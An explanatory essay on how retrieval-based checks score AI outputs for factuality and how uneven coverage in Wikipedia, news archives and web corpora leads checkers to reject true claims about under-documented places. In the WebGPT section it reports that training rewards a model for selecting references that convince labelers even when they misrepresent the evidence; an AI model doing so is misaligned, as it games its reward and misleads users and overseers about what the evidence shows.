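# How uneven world knowledge on the web limits retrieval-based checks on AI outputs

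## How AI outputs are checked against retrieved documents

A retrieval-based check judges an AI output by comparing its claims with documents found by a search. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently whether or not they have the facts, and they sometimes present false or invented information as fact. Researchers call this hallucination. Nobody can look up every sentence by hand, so developers give much of the work to a checker, which may be a program, a second language model or a person with a search engine. The checker looks for evidence and gives a verdict. All the material it could search is called its evidence pool, which is English Wikipedia in some set-ups and the indexed web in others.

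Evidence pools such as Wikipedia, news archives and web collections describe some places and topics in great detail and others barely at all, and a checker can't retrieve facts that nobody wrote down. The coverage of a place or topic is the share of true claims about it that at least one document in the pool confirms. A place with low coverage is under-documented. How useful a check is for such a place depends on how the checker gets from a claim to a verdict, and on what it does when it finds nothing.

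Developers use these checks to score models, usually to compare a new release with the last one. They also use the results as a reward during training, so that the model learns to write what the checker accepts. A check can also run while the user waits and block an answer that fails, or it can give human reviewers citations for each claim. When the checker fails to confirm a true claim, the harm depends on the use. The failure lowers the model's score, trains the model to avoid the subject, keeps the claim from the user, or costs a human reviewer some time.

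### One answer about a small town

The town in this example and the documents about it are invented. A user asks a chatbot about a market town. The chatbot answers that the town lies on the left bank of its river and has about 12,000 inhabitants, that its railway station opened in 1911, and that its weekly cattle market, held every Thursday, is the largest in the district.

The checker first splits the answer into single claims, because one sentence can contain both supported and unsupported facts. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 facts per ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed the two kinds. The answer about the town yields seven claims. For each claim, the checker sends a query, compares the retrieved passages with the claim, and chooses one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough evidence.

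| Claim | What the search finds | Verdict | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town lies on the left bank | A short encyclopaedia entry agrees | Supported | True |
| It has about 12,000 inhabitants | The same entry agrees | Supported | True |
| It has a railway station | A page on the history of the line agrees | Supported | True |
| The station opened in 1911 | The same page gives 1921 | Refuted | False |
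| The town has a weekly cattle market | Nothing | Not enough evidence | True |
| The market takes place on Thursdays | Nothing | Not enough evidence | True |
| It is the largest in the district | Nothing | Not enough evidence | True |

The checker found support for three of the seven claims, so the score is 0.43. Six of the claims are true, so a score based on truth would be 0.86. Any farmer in the district could have checked the claims in the last three rows, but the market days appear only in a printed municipal newsletter. If the model had invented the whole market, the checker would still have found no evidence about it and returned 0.43.

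### FActScore and SAFE

The scoring step has a standard form, which Min and colleagues set out for biographies. Take a response y, split it into "atomic facts" (short statements with one piece of information each), and choose a knowledge source C. Then:

f(y) = (atomic facts in y that C supports) ÷ (all atomic facts in y)

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. Declining a prompt therefore doesn't lower the score, and a short, cautious answer can score higher than a full one. The formula assumes that whether C supports a given fact is beyond dispute, that every fact counts equally, and that the contents of C neither conflict nor overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, makes the same assumptions.

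In the original experiment, Min and colleagues sampled 183 people who all had Wikipedia pages, and they chose biographies partly because Wikipedia covers people reasonably well. Their annotators discarded irrelevant facts and marked the others "Supported" or "Not-supported" against English Wikipedia, so a fact that Wikipedia contradicts and a fact that it omits get the same label. When the researchers went through 30 unsupported facts from the search engine Perplexity AI, they attributed 23% to contradiction with the page as a whole, often because the page would be expected to mention such a fact if it were true. One of their examples is a statement that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities, which his page does not mention. That inference has some force for a well-known actor, though I would not call it strong, and it has much less for the cattle market.

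Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the team automated it. Their program retrieves Wikipedia passages and gives them to a language model along with the fact, and the model labels the fact true or false. For each system tested, the best variant of the program came within two percentage points of the human score. These scores are averages, in which wrong rejections and wrong acceptances partly cancel, and the researchers warn that individual judgments are less reliable. The human labels, too, record whether Wikipedia supports a fact, so the comparison does not measure how many true facts Wikipedia lacks.

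SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, appeared in 2024 with LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers. According to *HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark paper, SAFE still splits answers into single facts but checks them through Google Search instead of a fixed source, with GPT-3.5 as the language model. This helps with the town, since a Wikipedia-only checker would have missed the railway page and therefore both station verdicts. SAFE also uses a different score, F1@K, which combines the share of claims that are supported with a recall term that compares the number of supported claims with K, the number of facts people would want in an answer. A true claim that no page supports therefore lowers both terms.

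How much it helps to search the whole web rather than Wikipedia alone depends on the subject. *FactAlign* (2024), a paper on training models to give long factual answers, replaced SAFE's Google Search with a Wikipedia retriever to save money. Its counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82, and it concluded that the swap made very little difference. That is believable for LongFact's topics, but it is weak evidence about a town whose railway is described on an enthusiast's website rather than on Wikipedia. The correlation was also weaker for unsupported claims, and "unsupported" is the verdict a missing page would produce.

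### From WebGPT to the system cards of 2026

Researchers began training models to show their evidence before either scoring method existed. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web through Bing, copy passages as it browsed, and write an answer from them. Human labelers compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and a reward model learned to predict which answer they would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest.

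The passages were included to help labelers, who can judge whether a passage supports a claim more quickly, and agree more often, than when they judge whether an arbitrary claim is true, which can take expertise and a long search. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure gives a model an incentive to pick references that labelers will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They also worried that citations make an answer look more authoritative, so users rely on it too much.

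*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) presented DeepMind's GopherCite, which had to back each answer with a verbatim quotation from a page that Google Search returned. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether it was supported, and their ratings helped determine the training reward. An answer counted as supported only if the quotation convinced the rater, with no extra information, that the whole answer was true. A correct answer about the Thursday market would therefore fail unless someone had written about the market on a web page.

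GopherCite also had an early run-time check. It declined to answer when the reward model's score for its best available answer was too low. On a filtered set of search-style questions, raters judged 80% of its answers plausible and supported when it answered everything, and 90% when it skipped the third of questions with the lowest scores. On questions that called for explanations, abstention raised the share from 67% to 80%. These results don't show which questions went unanswered, but a check that depends on available quotations seems likely to reject answers most often on subjects with few web pages.

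Laboratories now use language models with web access as graders and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the procedure for prompts from LongFact and FActScore. The company's o3 model lists all the relevant factual claims in a response. Other instances of o3 then check the claims in batches of ten, browsing the web and marking each one true, false or unsure. These labels correspond closely to supported, refuted and not enough evidence.

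For prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI also used a grader with web access and compared its judgments with those of humans. The two agreed on 75% of claims. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did. The 25% disagreement is large compared with the error rates the grader produces, though OpenAI's conclusion may be right. With browsing on, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives 4.5% incorrect claims for gpt-5-thinking and 12.7% for o3. On the LongFact and FActScore prompts, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* gives rates between 0.7% and 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking. Part of the gap may exist because FActScore prompts concern notable people, but the prompts also differ in other ways.

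The definition behind these rates matters for subjects with little written about them. For the ChatGPT-style prompts, OpenAI defines the hallucination rate as the percentage of factual claims that contain minor or major errors, so a claim counts against the model only if the grader identifies an error in it. FActScore gives credit only for claims that its source supports. In the answer about the town, the three claims about the market, out of seven in total, would ‌count against the model under FActScore but presumably not under OpenAI's definition.

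OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) uses much the same method as a year earlier, with harder prompts. The grader checks responses to three sets: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI reports the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. OpenAI selected the prompts by difficulty and stakes, not by geography or by how well their subjects are documented, and says that the rates do not describe ordinary use.

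To evaluate GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) returned to flagged conversations and measured whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the specific error the user had reported. The second measure depends less on search because a user has already pointed out the mistake. Outsiders have had trouble interpreting the published numbers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that the hallucination rate in Astra's launch announcement changed from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items.

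In the same month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a different approach, measuring factual accuracy with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark on 41 topics in which the model answers from memory, without web search. Each answer counts as correct, incorrect or an abstention, and the net score is correct minus incorrect answers. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5. It abstained less often, so it gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones. A closed-book test requires no search at grading time, but it still depends on the available evidence, because question writers need answers they can establish and are unlikely to ask about a market they cannot look up.

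### Groundedness and truth

Most of these procedures measure groundedness, which is how well an output agrees with the documents retrieved for it. Groundedness usually coincides with truth, which is why the checks are useful, but not always. The statement about the Thursday market is true, but no retrieved document supports it. If the railway page had repeated an old misprint and given 1911 as the opening date, the check would have counted that false date as supported.

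Nakano and colleagues give an example of WebGPT quoting from an unreliable source. Asked whether a wish made in a dream will succeed, WebGPT answered that one can make a wish come true by the power of thought. Menick and colleagues concluded from their own tests on trick questions that "not all claims supported by evidence are true".

Some benchmarks now test whether a model's answers agree with the data it is given separately from whether it can get facts right using memory or the web. Google's FACTS suite, from December 2025, calls these "contextual factuality" and "world knowledge factuality", as VentureBeat's *The 70% factuality ceiling* explains. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that no model it tested reached 70% overall, and that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search part of the suite. But Gemini 3 Pro did worse on the grounding part, scoring 69.0% against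 74.2%. Better models have been released since, but the result still shows that a new model can be better than its predecessor at finding facts and worse at staying faithful to a given document.

### What to do when the search finds nothing

Developers who act on the verdicts have to decide what to do with claims that the checker neither supports nor refutes. A "block unless supported" policy keeps these claims from the user, while a "pass unless refuted" policy lets them through.

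The choice of policy makes little difference for a well-documented city, where the documents support or contradict most claims, but it affects almost half the answer about the town. The first policy keeps the claims about the river bank, the population and the existence of the station, but removes three true claims about the market along with the wrong date. Those three are false rejections, which are true claims that the checker marks as unsupported or false. The second policy removes only the date, which is a better result here only because the model happened to be right about the market. If the model had invented the market, the user would have received three false acceptances, which are false claims that the checker supports or lets through.

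GopherCite's training and FActScore's formula both, in effect, treat a claim as an error unless a document supports it. A count of proven errors accepts a claim unless a document refutes it. Both policies put under-documented places at a disadvantage. The first tends to leave people there with less information, and the second with less protection against invented claims, because there are fewer documents to refute them. Which is worse depends on the use. The risk of a wrong dose is a good reason to block unsupported claims in a medical answer, but I doubt that the risk of a wrong market day is a good reason to block them.

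### The confirmation rate

The share of true claims that a checker actually confirms is its confirmation rate. It is the product of four probabilities:

confirmation rate = P(document exists) × P(it is indexed) × P(it is retrieved) × P(it is read correctly)

The first factor is coverage, the chance that a supporting document exists. The second is the chance that a search engine has indexed the document if it exists. The third is the chance that the checker's query retrieves the document if it is indexed, and the fourth is the chance that the checker recognises the support in it if it is retrieved. Because each probability is conditional on the step before, the probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent.

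A checker can do well at every step and still fail to confirm many true claims. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps succeeds with probability 0.9. The checker then confirms 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66, of true claims. For a thinly documented town, the rate might be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.22. Under "block unless supported", the checker would withhold 34 of every 100 true claims in the first case and 78 in the second.

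Scores shift in the same way. Suppose that 90% of a model's claims are true in both settings and that the checker never confirms a false one. The measured score is then 0.9 times the confirmation rate, which gives 0.59 in the first setting and 0.19 in the second. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that the model is far less accurate in the second setting, even though its accuracy is the same in both.

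The factors also tend to rise and fall together. If five indexed pages confirm a fact, and each has an independent 0.6 chance of turning up in the search, the chance that at least one does is 0.99. If only one page confirms it, the chance is 0.6. Having many pages about a capital city therefore helps at the retrieval step as well as at the first step.

Better technology can fix only part of this problem. In the second example, perfect retrieval and reading would raise the confirmation rate from 0.22 to 0.40, and complete indexing would raise it further to 0.50. It could go no higher because the other half of the true claims have no document to confirm them.

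## Which places and topics Wikipedia covers

Wikipedia is one of the most common sources of evidence for checkers such as FActScore and FactAlign. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Good is Your Wikipedia* that benchmarks in many languages also use Wikipedia text, including the question-answering sets XQuAD, MLQA and TyDiQA-GoldP. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, cites an analysis of over 5,000 prompts in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini cited or paraphrased Wikipedia on 58% of definitional and factual queries.

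A topic that Wikipedia omits may therefore be missing from a model's training text, from the test questions and from the evidence a checker retrieves. Tests drawn from Wikipedia don't reveal this gap, because every question has a Wikipedia page that answers it. A checker can score very well on such a test and still fail on questions about the cattle market.

*Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) reports that Wikipedia had over 66 million articles in 342 languages at the end of 2025, about 7 million of them in English. It is harder to establish how much of the world these articles cover, because coverage, as defined above, is a share of true claims, and nobody has a list of all the true claims about a country such as Malawi. *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)* (2020) notes that the community also lacked tools to identify which topics matter most.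 Researchers therefore count articles, coordinates or people as rough proxies for coverage.

### From the Oxford map to the counts of 2026

*The Geographically Uneven Coverage of Wikipedia*, from the Oxford Internet Institute, includes the best-known picture of the imbalance, a map of articles from 44 language editions as of November 2012. The map shows only articles with a geotag, which is a set of coordinates attached to the text. It excludes articles with more than four geotags, since these were mostly lists, and places each remaining article at its most frequent location. Slightly more than half of the 3,336,473 articles fall inside a circle over Europe that contains about 2.5% of the world's land.

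Comparing coverage by land area exaggerates the imbalance somewhat, because few people live in the Sahara or Siberia. The imbalance was still very large relative to population, as Africa had 14% of the world's people but about 2.6% of the geotagged articles. Coverage also varied widely within Africa. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Information Imbalance*, which used data from February 2013, South Africa had about 8,500 articles, while Rwanda, Burundi, Sierra Leone and six other countries had fewer than 600 each.

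Dittus and Graham (2019), in *Wikipedia's Global Geography*, found more than 7 million geotags across 300 languages in data from early 2018. They describe this as a tenfold increase, but their earlier map had plotted about 700,000 points from English Wikipedia alone, and they acknowledge that the added languages account for part of the growth. Compared with the 3.3 million articles of 2012, the increase is closer to a doubling, though this compares geotags with articles. Central and Western Europe and North America still had far denser coverage than most other regions. In country maps from the same year, the Oxford Internet Institute found that Africa had almost twice Europe's population but only 15% as many articles, which is roughly a twelfth as many per person. Antarctica had more articles than most African countries.

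A more recent estimate puts Africa's share of Wikipedia articles at around 10%. Anusha Alikhan, chief communications officer of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation that hosts Wikipedia, gave this figure to SciDev.Net, which reported it in *African science and tech ‘missing’ from Wikipedia* (2025). It is not directly comparable with the earlier 2.6%, which covers only articles with coordinates, and it comes without a method. Some growth is likely, given what Dittus and Graham saw, but its size cannot be calculated from these two figures.

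The newest regional count is Kronk's, which counts people in Wikidata, the free database that stores facts for Wikipedia and its sister projects as machine-readable statements (a person's country of citizenship, for example). On 6 August 2026 Kronk downloaded the entries for about 6.5 million people. Western Europe and North America accounted for approximately 53% of the citizenship statements and 14% of the world's population, a ratio of 3.8. (Kronk gives 5.5, which does not follow from those percentages.) Norway had 3.39% of the statements and Indonesia 4.07%, but Indonesia has around fifty times as many inhabitants, so Norway had about forty times as many statements per person.

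These shares are approximate because only 38% of the entries state a citizenship, and editors may fill in that field more often for some countries than for others. The birthplace data is also incomplete. Kronk classified 2.48% of birthplaces as rural, against a global baseline of 27.4%, but could not classify the recorded birthplaces of another 508,270 people, often because the places lacked coordinates. Villages seem more likely than cities to lack them. If all of those places were rural, the rural share would rise to about 24%, still below the baseline. The baseline is itself low for this database, because many of the people in it were born when most of humanity lived in the countryside.

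### What an article count hides

The second-largest Wikipedia by number of articles is in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines. It has about 6 million articles but relatively few active users. Seets and colleagues explain that a program named Lsjbot, built by the linguist Sverker Johansson, automatically created articles in Cebuano and Swedish. Article counts are therefore a poor guide to an encyclopedia's quality, since they rank the Cebuano Wikipedia above the German one.

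Tatariya and colleagues tested how much of this material was more than repetition. They took every edition except English and applied three filters that developers normally use to clean text scraped from the web. A script filter removed characters from writing systems that the language does not use. An exact-match filter removed articles whose text was identical to another's. A near-duplicate filter estimated the overlap between articles, using the Jaccard similarity:

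J(A, B) = (pieces of text found in both A and B) ÷ (pieces of text found in either)

The filter discarded articles that scored above 0.85.

| Filter | Documents removed | Characters removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong script | 0.01% | 3.33% |
| Exact duplicates | 1% | 0.16% |
| Near-duplicates | 28.33% | 8.18% |
| All three | 29.36% | 11.68% |

Most of the removed articles were short, so the share of documents removed is much higher than the share of characters. The share removed also varied greatly between editions. The near-duplicate filter removed 80% of the Cebuano articles, 58% of the Vietnamese and 47% of the Swedish. Yorùbá is spoken by tens of millions of people, mainly in Nigeria, but its edition lost almost 60% of its 33,819 documents to the exact-match filter alone. Many of them contained only the word *Ìtokasí*, meaning "Reference". In Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, 48 pages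 about different places had the same single sentence as their text. An article count treats those as 48 places covered, but a checker could learn from them only roughly where each place is.

The audit was meant for people who train language models, so its results don't apply directly to checkers. Tatariya and colleagues measured repetition, which is a nuisance in training data but may be harmless in evidence. One of their examples of near-duplicates is a set of Pangasinan articles on regions of the Philippines. The sentences are the same, but each article gives its own region's population and area, so a checker could use it to confirm a claim about either. The 29.36% figure therefore probably overstates the loss for checking. But the filters also let through text that is fluent and wrong, including machine-translated passages in small editions.

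Small Wikipedia editions can still be good quality. Tatariya and colleagues sorted the editions into four tiers by how much of each survived the filters, and 113 editions in the least-resourced languages were in the top tier, which suggests that committed volunteers maintain them. However, an edition with little text is of little help to a checker, even if that text is clean.

In some editions, articles become much less detailed beyond the most-linked topics. *Utilizing citation index and synthetic quality measure to compare Wikipedia languages* (Lewoniewski, Węcel and Abramowicz, 2025) scored articles in 55 editions from 0 to 100 on length, references, reference density, images and sections, relative to the best articles in the same language. It ranked the articles in each topic by how many other articles link to them. In the Azerbaijani edition, the ten most-linked articles on cities averaged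 62.91, while the top hundred averaged 35.7. Some topics showed the opposite pattern (the average for Arabic articles on events rose from 28.42 to 51.97), and the score measures form more than content. Still, the market town would rank far below the hundredth most-linked place in any language, and the Azerbaijani figures suggest that a checker might find little detail about it.

A checker that searches only English Wikipedia also misses material. Proven and Areia (2025), in *Evaluating the diversity of scientific discourse on twenty-one multilingual Wikipedias*, found that twenty other editions cite 1.5 million scholarly publications that the English one does not. Editions also vary widely in how much of their content covers their own speakers' territory and culture. In the *Wikipedia Cultural Diversity Dataset* (2019), such articles make up 15.58% of an edition on average, ranging from 74.8%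 in Muscogee, a Native American language, to 0.04% in Waray, a language of the Philippines. Tatariya and colleagues cite an estimate that bots wrote about 90% of the Waray edition. A checker searching that edition for facts about Waray-speaking towns would find almost nothing on local life.

### Politics, women and unwritten knowledge

Wikipedia can cover a subject thinly even in a country that has plenty of articles. Wilfahrt and Michelitch, political scientists who teach African politics, counted the English-language entries that Wikipedia's topic classifier labels as politics or government for *Improving Open-Source Information on African Politics, One Student at a Time*. Nigeria had a third as many as Mexico, although English is Nigeria's official language and Spanish Wikipedia covers Mexico much better than the English edition does. They also recorded the number of words and references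 on eight basic pages for each country, including those on the constitution, the current and first leaders, the main parties and the last two elections, and counted missing pages as zero. Page quality varied widely within some countries, with better entries for prominent first presidents and well-established parties. Wilfahrt and Michelitch call their figures illustrative, and the classifier files some events, such as civil wars, under history. The shortage still matters for checking AI outputs because claims about parties and elections are among those that people most want checked.

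Wikipedia's coverage of African science looks even worse. Alikhan's "less than one per cent" could be the share of Africa's articles that cover science and technology, or Africa's share of all science coverage. SciDev.Net's report supports both readings. Either way, a checker that relies on Wikipedia will find little about a Kenyan laboratory.

Roughly 20% of English Wikipedia's biographies are about women, according to Koren (2025) in *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia*. Wikidata includes many people who have no English article, and Kronk found that 28.71% of the people there with a stated gender were women. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Bridging Wikipedia’s Gender Gap, One Article at a Time* describes research which found that women artists and scientists had less complete infoboxes (the panels of key facts beside an article), and that articles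 on institutions or mentors mentioned women less often. Such mentions give a checker a second or third page on which to find a fact.

Some checkers query Wikidata directly, and it has gaps of its own. *Filling in the Blanks* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 papers on these gaps and sorted the gaps by gender, race, socio-economic level, occupation, citizenship, culture, language and how recent the subject is. One of those papers found that Western artists typically had four times as many statements as non-Western artists, and that Western artworks had nine times as many as non-Western artworks. Another found that 11 languages accounted for half of the content. In Kronk's newer figures, 88.1% of people's entries have a short description in English, 8.4% in Hindi and 1.8% in Swahili. Ripoll and colleagues distinguish missing entries from incomplete ones. Counts of entries don't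 show which are incomplete, but a checker that needs a person's birth date is no better off for finding an entry without it.

Oral knowledge is the hardest to count because it leaves no entries, but its absence is easier to see in a test. In *Whose Facts Count*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) audited SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short questions, each with a single indisputable answer. They found 128 questions about Colombia, including 117 about when a municipality was founded, and traced those 117 to one contributor. Excluding Colombia, 234 questions, or 5.41% of the test, concerned places that they class as the Global South. One of the Colombian questions is about the year Sonsón, in Antioquia, was founded, which a written record gives. The place's history before it became a municipality does not fit a format that requires a single short, indisputable answer.

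Zahra and colleagues gave every SimpleQA question a mark that, in their scoring scheme, means the evidence is mainly English and alternatives exist. That doesn't support their statement that every question requires English-language archives. Their more cautious point, that oral, contested or local knowledge fits the benchmark less easily than dates in documents do, is better supported. Such knowledge also fits less easily into Wikipedia, largely because of its rules on sources.

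### Who writes, and what they may cite

Wikipedia's editors are a small and unrepresentative group. About 600,000 accounts edit each month, just under half of them on the English edition. Alikhan puts Africans at 2% of editors, and Koren puts women at roughly 10–15%. Politics also affects who edits. China has blocked Wikipedia on the mainland since April 2019, and many people there use Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, instead.

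Editors tend to write about their own surroundings, so where they live affects what gets an article. The Oxford researchers found that a country's population, its fixed broadband connections and the number of edits its people made largely explained how many articles it had in 2013. The model does not establish causation, since a country with many articles may also attract more editors. Oxford Internet Institute researchers suspected such a cycle, in which places with few articles remain poorly covered. Nigeria, Ghana and Uganda had fewer articles than the model predicted, while Mali, Chad and Niger had more, possibly because outsiders had added articles for the sake of completeness.

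Outsiders write much of Wikipedia's content about poorer regions. In 2014, editors in Africa made slightly fewer edits than editors in the Netherlands. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Explaining locally-contributed content in Wikipedia about Sub-Saharan Africa* reports that people in North America and Europe created most of the content about their own regions, while locals created only a small minority of the content about Latin America and the Middle East. A volunteer in Rotterdam can use a census table and an atlas to write a sound entry on a town in Chad, with its population and coordinates, but the entry will very probably omit the town's market.

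More local editors would help, but they would still have to follow Wikipedia's rules. English Wikipedia generally gives a subject its own article only if reliable, independent sources have covered it in some depth, a standard called notability. Facts in an article must be verifiable in a published source, so editors may not add something just because they know it. Inhabited places with legal recognition usually qualify for an article even when they are tiny, which helps explain why so many villages have nearly empty pages. In the invented example, an editor could cite the printed municipal newsletter for the market days, since Wikipedia accepts offline sources, but someone would need to have a copy. The editor could not rely on the farmer's word or on an elder's unpublished account of how the town began.

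Because of these rules, gaps in published writing become gaps in Wikipedia. Job Mwaura, an anthropologist at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, told SciDev.Net that foreign-owned journals do not favour knowledge from Africa and that many African governments and universities fund too little research. As a result, an editor who wants to write about a Kenyan laboratory has fewer articles to cite. Ripoll and colleagues reviewed work which concluded that the gender gap in Wikidata appears to reflect society or the available sources more than its editors' actions. However, they attribute the gap between Western and non-Western artists to the editors, because it does not match the number or notability of the artists.

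The way editors apply the rules may add to the gaps. The Signpost (2021), a newspaper run by Wikipedia's volunteers, discussed a study by Tripodi on nominations for deletion. Between January 2017 and February 2020, women's share of English biographies rose from 16.83% to 18.25%, yet each month women were the subjects of more than 25% of the biographies that editors nominated for deletion. The Signpost's reviewer accepted that the difference was statistically significant but compared it to the Berkeley admissions case, in which an overall gap between men and women largely disappears when the data are split by department. If editors nominate new articles more often than old ones, and new articles are more often about women, the gap in nominations could arise without any bias against women in individual decisions, though the figures do not rule out such bias.

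Editors have a good case for the rules. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, usually under a pseudonym, so readers cannot judge a statement by who wrote it and need a source they can look up. Without that requirement, someone could add an invented cattle market as easily as a real one. Koren also argues that much of the gender gap reflects how few women past societies allowed to become prominent. Women were 8.2% of the 110 people in editors' most selective list of the most important subjects and 16.8% of the 14,645 in their broadest. He extrapolates from these lists to suggest that women should be the subjects of roughly 25% of biographies in an encyclopedia with about 2 million. Koren calls the extrapolation "rather pseudo-scientific", and the lists come from the same community whose judgment is in question, but the share of women clearly rises as the lists get broader.

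Koren's argument is about which people an encyclopedia should include, whereas a checker needs evidence for whatever a user asks about. A woman who ran a district hospital in 1950 may not meet Wikipedia's notability rule, and a checker will then be unable to confirm true statements about her, however fair the rule is. Dropping the rule would not help much, because if Wikipedia accepted unsourced statements, checkers would confirm more false claims about small places as well as more true ones, and could not tell them apart. More published writing about the hospital and the market, in local newspapers, official records or research, would help by giving editors sources to cite.

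## What news archives and web corpora leave out

A checker that searches the whole web can use a local newspaper or an official record even if Wikipedia doesn't cite it. If a regional paper had listed the days of the cattle market on its website, the checker could confirm the chatbot's claim about Thursdays. But the chance of finding such a page varies widely between countries and languages, and some of the best local evidence is not online.

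### News by country

Common Crawl, a non-profit, regularly copies a large part of the web and lets anyone use the copies. It also keeps a news archive. In *Infini-News*, Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) turned this archive into a searchable index of 1.36 billion articles from August 2016 to April 2026, and identified the outlet's home country for 83% of them. American outlets supplied 22.2% of the total, German ones 5.5% and Italian ones 4.5%. India supplied 3.9% and Greece 1.6%, but India has about 140 times as many people, so Greece had more than fifty times as many articles per person. None of the fifteen countries with the most articles is in Africa.

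These figures are based on where outlets are located, so a British paper's report from Malawi counts as British. Some of the gap may come from the method. Lazzaroni and colleagues could not determine where 42% of the websites were based, mostly ones with general endings such as .com, and they relied partly on Wikidata, which has known gaps. The crawler behind the archive finds articles through news feeds and sitemaps, so it misses a paper that posts its stories only on Facebook. But it does reach many small outlets, and two-thirds of the websites in the index are outside the million most visited.

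Foreign newspapers can fill only some of the gaps. Madureira, Niekler and colleagues (2026), in *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands*, collected almost 55,000 German-language articles from 2000 to 2024 about landslides outside Germany. They grouped the articles into bursts of coverage and found 314 about Italy, 306 about Switzerland and 136 about Indonesia. Of 244 countries and territories, 92 had no articles, though some of those are probably too flat or too small to have many landslides.

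To allow for such differences, the team compared the coverage with a disaster database and a World Bank hazard map. Southern and Western Europe received more coverage than expected from their landslides, and South-Eastern Asia received less. Developed countries (the study's "Global North", based on a United Nations classification) had a larger share of the coverage than of the landslides. The database also leaves out many small disasters, and global inventories tend to be more complete where reporting is better. If the database misses more landslides in poor countries, the real imbalance is larger than measured.

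In *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched about 42 million articles for reports of 470 natural disasters and terrorist attacks from the first half of 2020. The median event had 13 articles in English, 1.5 in Spanish and none in French. The French collection was only a tenth the size of the English one, which explains part of the difference. Events with no articles matter most for a checker, because one good article can confirm that a storm happened.

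Coverage rose with the number of deaths, the GDP of the affected country and its trade with the reporting country. Cai and colleagues suggest that GDP, more than geography, explains why African disasters get less coverage. They also cite earlier work on American television news, which found that a disaster in Africa might have to kill 40 times as many people as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage. All 470 events came from expert-maintained databases, and the researchers kept only the deadlier attacks. Smaller events, and those that no database lists, presumably get even less coverage.

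National totals also hide thinly covered places in rich countries. The *Infini-News* index has 301 million American articles, but that number does not show how many concern a rural county in Mississippi. Local newspapers have been closing across the United States for two decades. When one closes, there may be nobody left to report a council vote or a change of market day, and its old articles may disappear if the owner stops paying for the website. This presumably weakens retrieval-based checks, but the effect is hard to measure. Thin coverage is easier to show for languages. Irish is an official language of a rich country, but the index has only about 9,000 articles in it, compared with about 42,000 in Yorùbá, although Irish speakers also have a large English-language press.

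### Events that nobody reports

Suppose a storm takes the roof off the market hall in the invented town. A checker can confirm this only if a witness told someone, that person published it, and a search can still find the page; otherwise, the search returns nothing.

Researchers can rarely count unreported events, because that requires a second record that does not depend on the press. Weidmann (2015), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, used such a record, a military dataset containing almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. He checked which attacks had appeared in the international news and found that those in areas with mobile-phone coverage were more likely to be reported, probably because witnesses with a signal can call journalists, and journalists can call back to check.

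Weidmann tested Pierskalla and Hollenbach's 2013 claim that mobile coverage increased violence in Africa by helping armed groups coordinate. Mobile coverage was associated with more violence in the Afghan news data, but not in the military data. In the African data, he found that the apparent effect of phones was smaller for deadlier attacks, as expected if the press misses small attacks more often than large ones.

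Hollenbach and Pierskalla replied in 2017 that the effect held at every level of severity. It also held when they added invented attacks to areas without phone coverage, to simulate a press that missed up to 25% of the events there. Whether phones cause violence therefore remains in dispute. But Hollenbach and Pierskalla also accepted that small attacks in unconnected areas are more likely to go unreported, which is the important point for a checker. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the exchange.

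Even when the press reports a remote attack, it may leave out the detail a claim depends on. In another comparison with the Afghan military records, Weidmann found that reports from rural or very insecure areas often named only a district or province. A checker could then confirm that an attack took place in the district, but not in a particular village. Reported casualty numbers were fairly reliable.

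Some events are missing only temporarily. ACLED, the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project, employs people to turn reports of political violence and protest into a database, which it updates weekly. Razakason and colleagues downloaded the database every week for almost a year and noted when each African event first appeared. It had 445 events from the week of 17 June 2024 at the end of that month, and 870 by late December. A checker that used the database in early July would have missed almost half of the events later recorded for that week.

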